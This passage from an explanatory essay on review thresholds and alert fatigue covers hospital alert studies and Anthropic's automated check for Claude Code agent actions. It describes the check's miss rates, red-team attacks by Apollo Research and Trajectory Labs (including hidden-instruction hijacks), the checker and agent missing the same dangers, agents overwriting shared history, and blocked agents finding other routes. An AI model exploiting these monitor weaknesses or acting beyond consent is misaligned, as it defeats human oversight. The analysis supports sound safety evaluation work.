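Removing a whole class of alerts can also discard useful ones. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* that the share of drug orders with an alert fell from 25.6% to 16%, while the share of alerted orders that clinicians cancelled rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. The number of these cancellations fell from 3,249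 to 2,884, so some of the discarded warnings had probably been changing decisions. Clinicians also heeded drug-allergy alerts slightly less often than before. They paid little more attention to the remaining alerts overall, perhaps because nearly 40,000 orders still triggered one in five months.

An organization that is unsure about an alert can keep the information but stop it from interrupting people. A hospital did this with a pop-up about medicines that had been on hold for more than two days. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) reports that clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 in six months. The typical hold lasted 85.6 hours, up from 81.5, a difference that could be due to chance, and staff reported no more safety problems than before.

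### Automated first reviewers

An automated check needs the same tests as a human reviewer. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the check that approves actions in Claude Code, which then ran on the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model. The full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones from real sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The gap between 17% and 5.7% is a reason not to rely on invented test cases. Sending a password file to an unknown website is plainly wrong, but many real dangers depend on what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions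 but found no fix that did more good than harm.

The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic also collected those actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the check may be worse at catching those.

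False alarms from this check usually do little harm, which makes a cautious setting easier to accept. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so the user often loses only a little time.

#### Apollo Research's retest

Outsiders can find weaknesses that a check's designers missed. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then gave the check more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work.

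Apollo withheld some of its attacks from Anthropic. Of these, the improved check caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught. Testing on withheld attacks matters because Anthropic could have fixed the examples it had seen without fixing the underlying weakness. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That result includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so it may make the check look slightly better than it is. Anthropic also cautions that this isn't the miss rate for real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the check.

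In another test, Trajectory Labs, also working for Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the check switched on. The 3/n formula gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. But ten runs of the same scenario are much alike, and counting each scenario only once raises the bound to about 4%. The models also resisted nearly every attack without the check, so the test provides little evidence about what the check adds.

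#### When two checks miss the same things

Two checks that each miss 10% of dangers will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same dangers.

A Claude model that checks a Claude agent may share the agent's mistakes. If similar training has taught both models that a vague request counts as permission, the agent will act on such a request and the checker will approve the action. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't correct a mistake that both models share.

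People can also miss the same dangers as software. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the software check allowed 116 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only 6 of these, but would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. The commands the software missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

A different kind of check is therefore more useful than another similar one. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright in their settings. Such a rule doesn't require judging what the user meant. A model from another company may also make different mistakes, but only a test on the same dangerous cases can show whether it does.

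### How many cases people should receive

An automated check usually produces a risk score, and the organisation has to decide how high the score must be before a person looks at the case. It is better to start with the number of cases that people can read well and set the threshold to produce that number. Many designers would instead choose the threshold first and leave the reviewers to cope with however many cases arrive.

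Planted cases can show what the number is. If reviewers catch most planted dangers when they receive 50 cases a day and far fewer when they receive 100, the limit lies somewhere between. Three reviewers who can each handle 50 could then divide their day's 150 cases like this:

- 125 cases with the highest risk scores
- 15 cleared cases chosen at random
- 10 planted cases.

If the workload doubles, the threshold has to rise and more dangers may get through, but the random audits give the organisation a chance to notice. In high-stakes work, any flagged case that nobody has time to read should wait until someone reviews it.

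Before Anthropic released its own check, a Nuro engineer built a prototype that approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person. If an agent takes 500 actions a day, that person would have about 50 to review. Grouping those actions into plans could help further, since Claude Code users question plans far more often than single commands.

### What reviewers are rewarded for

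None of these checks will last if reviewers suffer for using them. Hasan Ahmad, a senior medical informatics official at Parkview Health, helped cut the hospital group's interruptive alerts by about a quarter. In SeamlessMD's *Why deleting EHR alerts is the safest thing you'll do this year*, Ahmad explains that nobody gets into trouble for an alert that appears too often, but a proposal to turn one off makes everyone imagine the worst.

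Measuring missed threats but not false alarms can make overcaution worse. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for the share of planted threats they catch, but the system in Buser and colleagues' study didn't properly record false alarms. A screener could raise that score by stopping more bags, including harmless ones.

Suppose one reviewer catches 9 of 10 dangers planted as a test and delays 400 of 1,000 harmless projects, while another catches 8 and delays 50. If their organisation publishes only misses, the first reviewer will look better. If it also publishes false alarms and waiting times, readers can judge whether catching one more danger in ten justified 350 more delays. It would if the danger were a biological weapon, but not if it were a badly worded email.

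Waiting times are easy to record, but false alarms are harder, because nobody can observe whether a project that never started would have been harmless. The organisation can have a second reviewer examine a random sample of refusals without seeing the original verdict. It should do the same for projects that applicants abandoned during review, which would otherwise be missing from the figures.

Reviewers also need protection when a sound decision turns out badly. Someone who clears 2,000 cases a year, each with a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, should expect to clear about one dangerous case a year. If the break-even threshold for examining a case is 0.1%, clearing all 2,000 was the right decision. If the organisation punishes the reviewer for the dangerous one, other reviewers will learn to examine everything.

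No ward manager in the Melbourne hospitals had to defend the risk alone, because a committee had agreed beforehand on the acceptable increase in falls. A review body can also write down its threshold, have senior managers approve it, and judge reviewers by whether they read the case and applied the rule. This shouldn't excuse a reviewer who approved a file without opening it, or managers who kept a rule after audits had shown it was failing.
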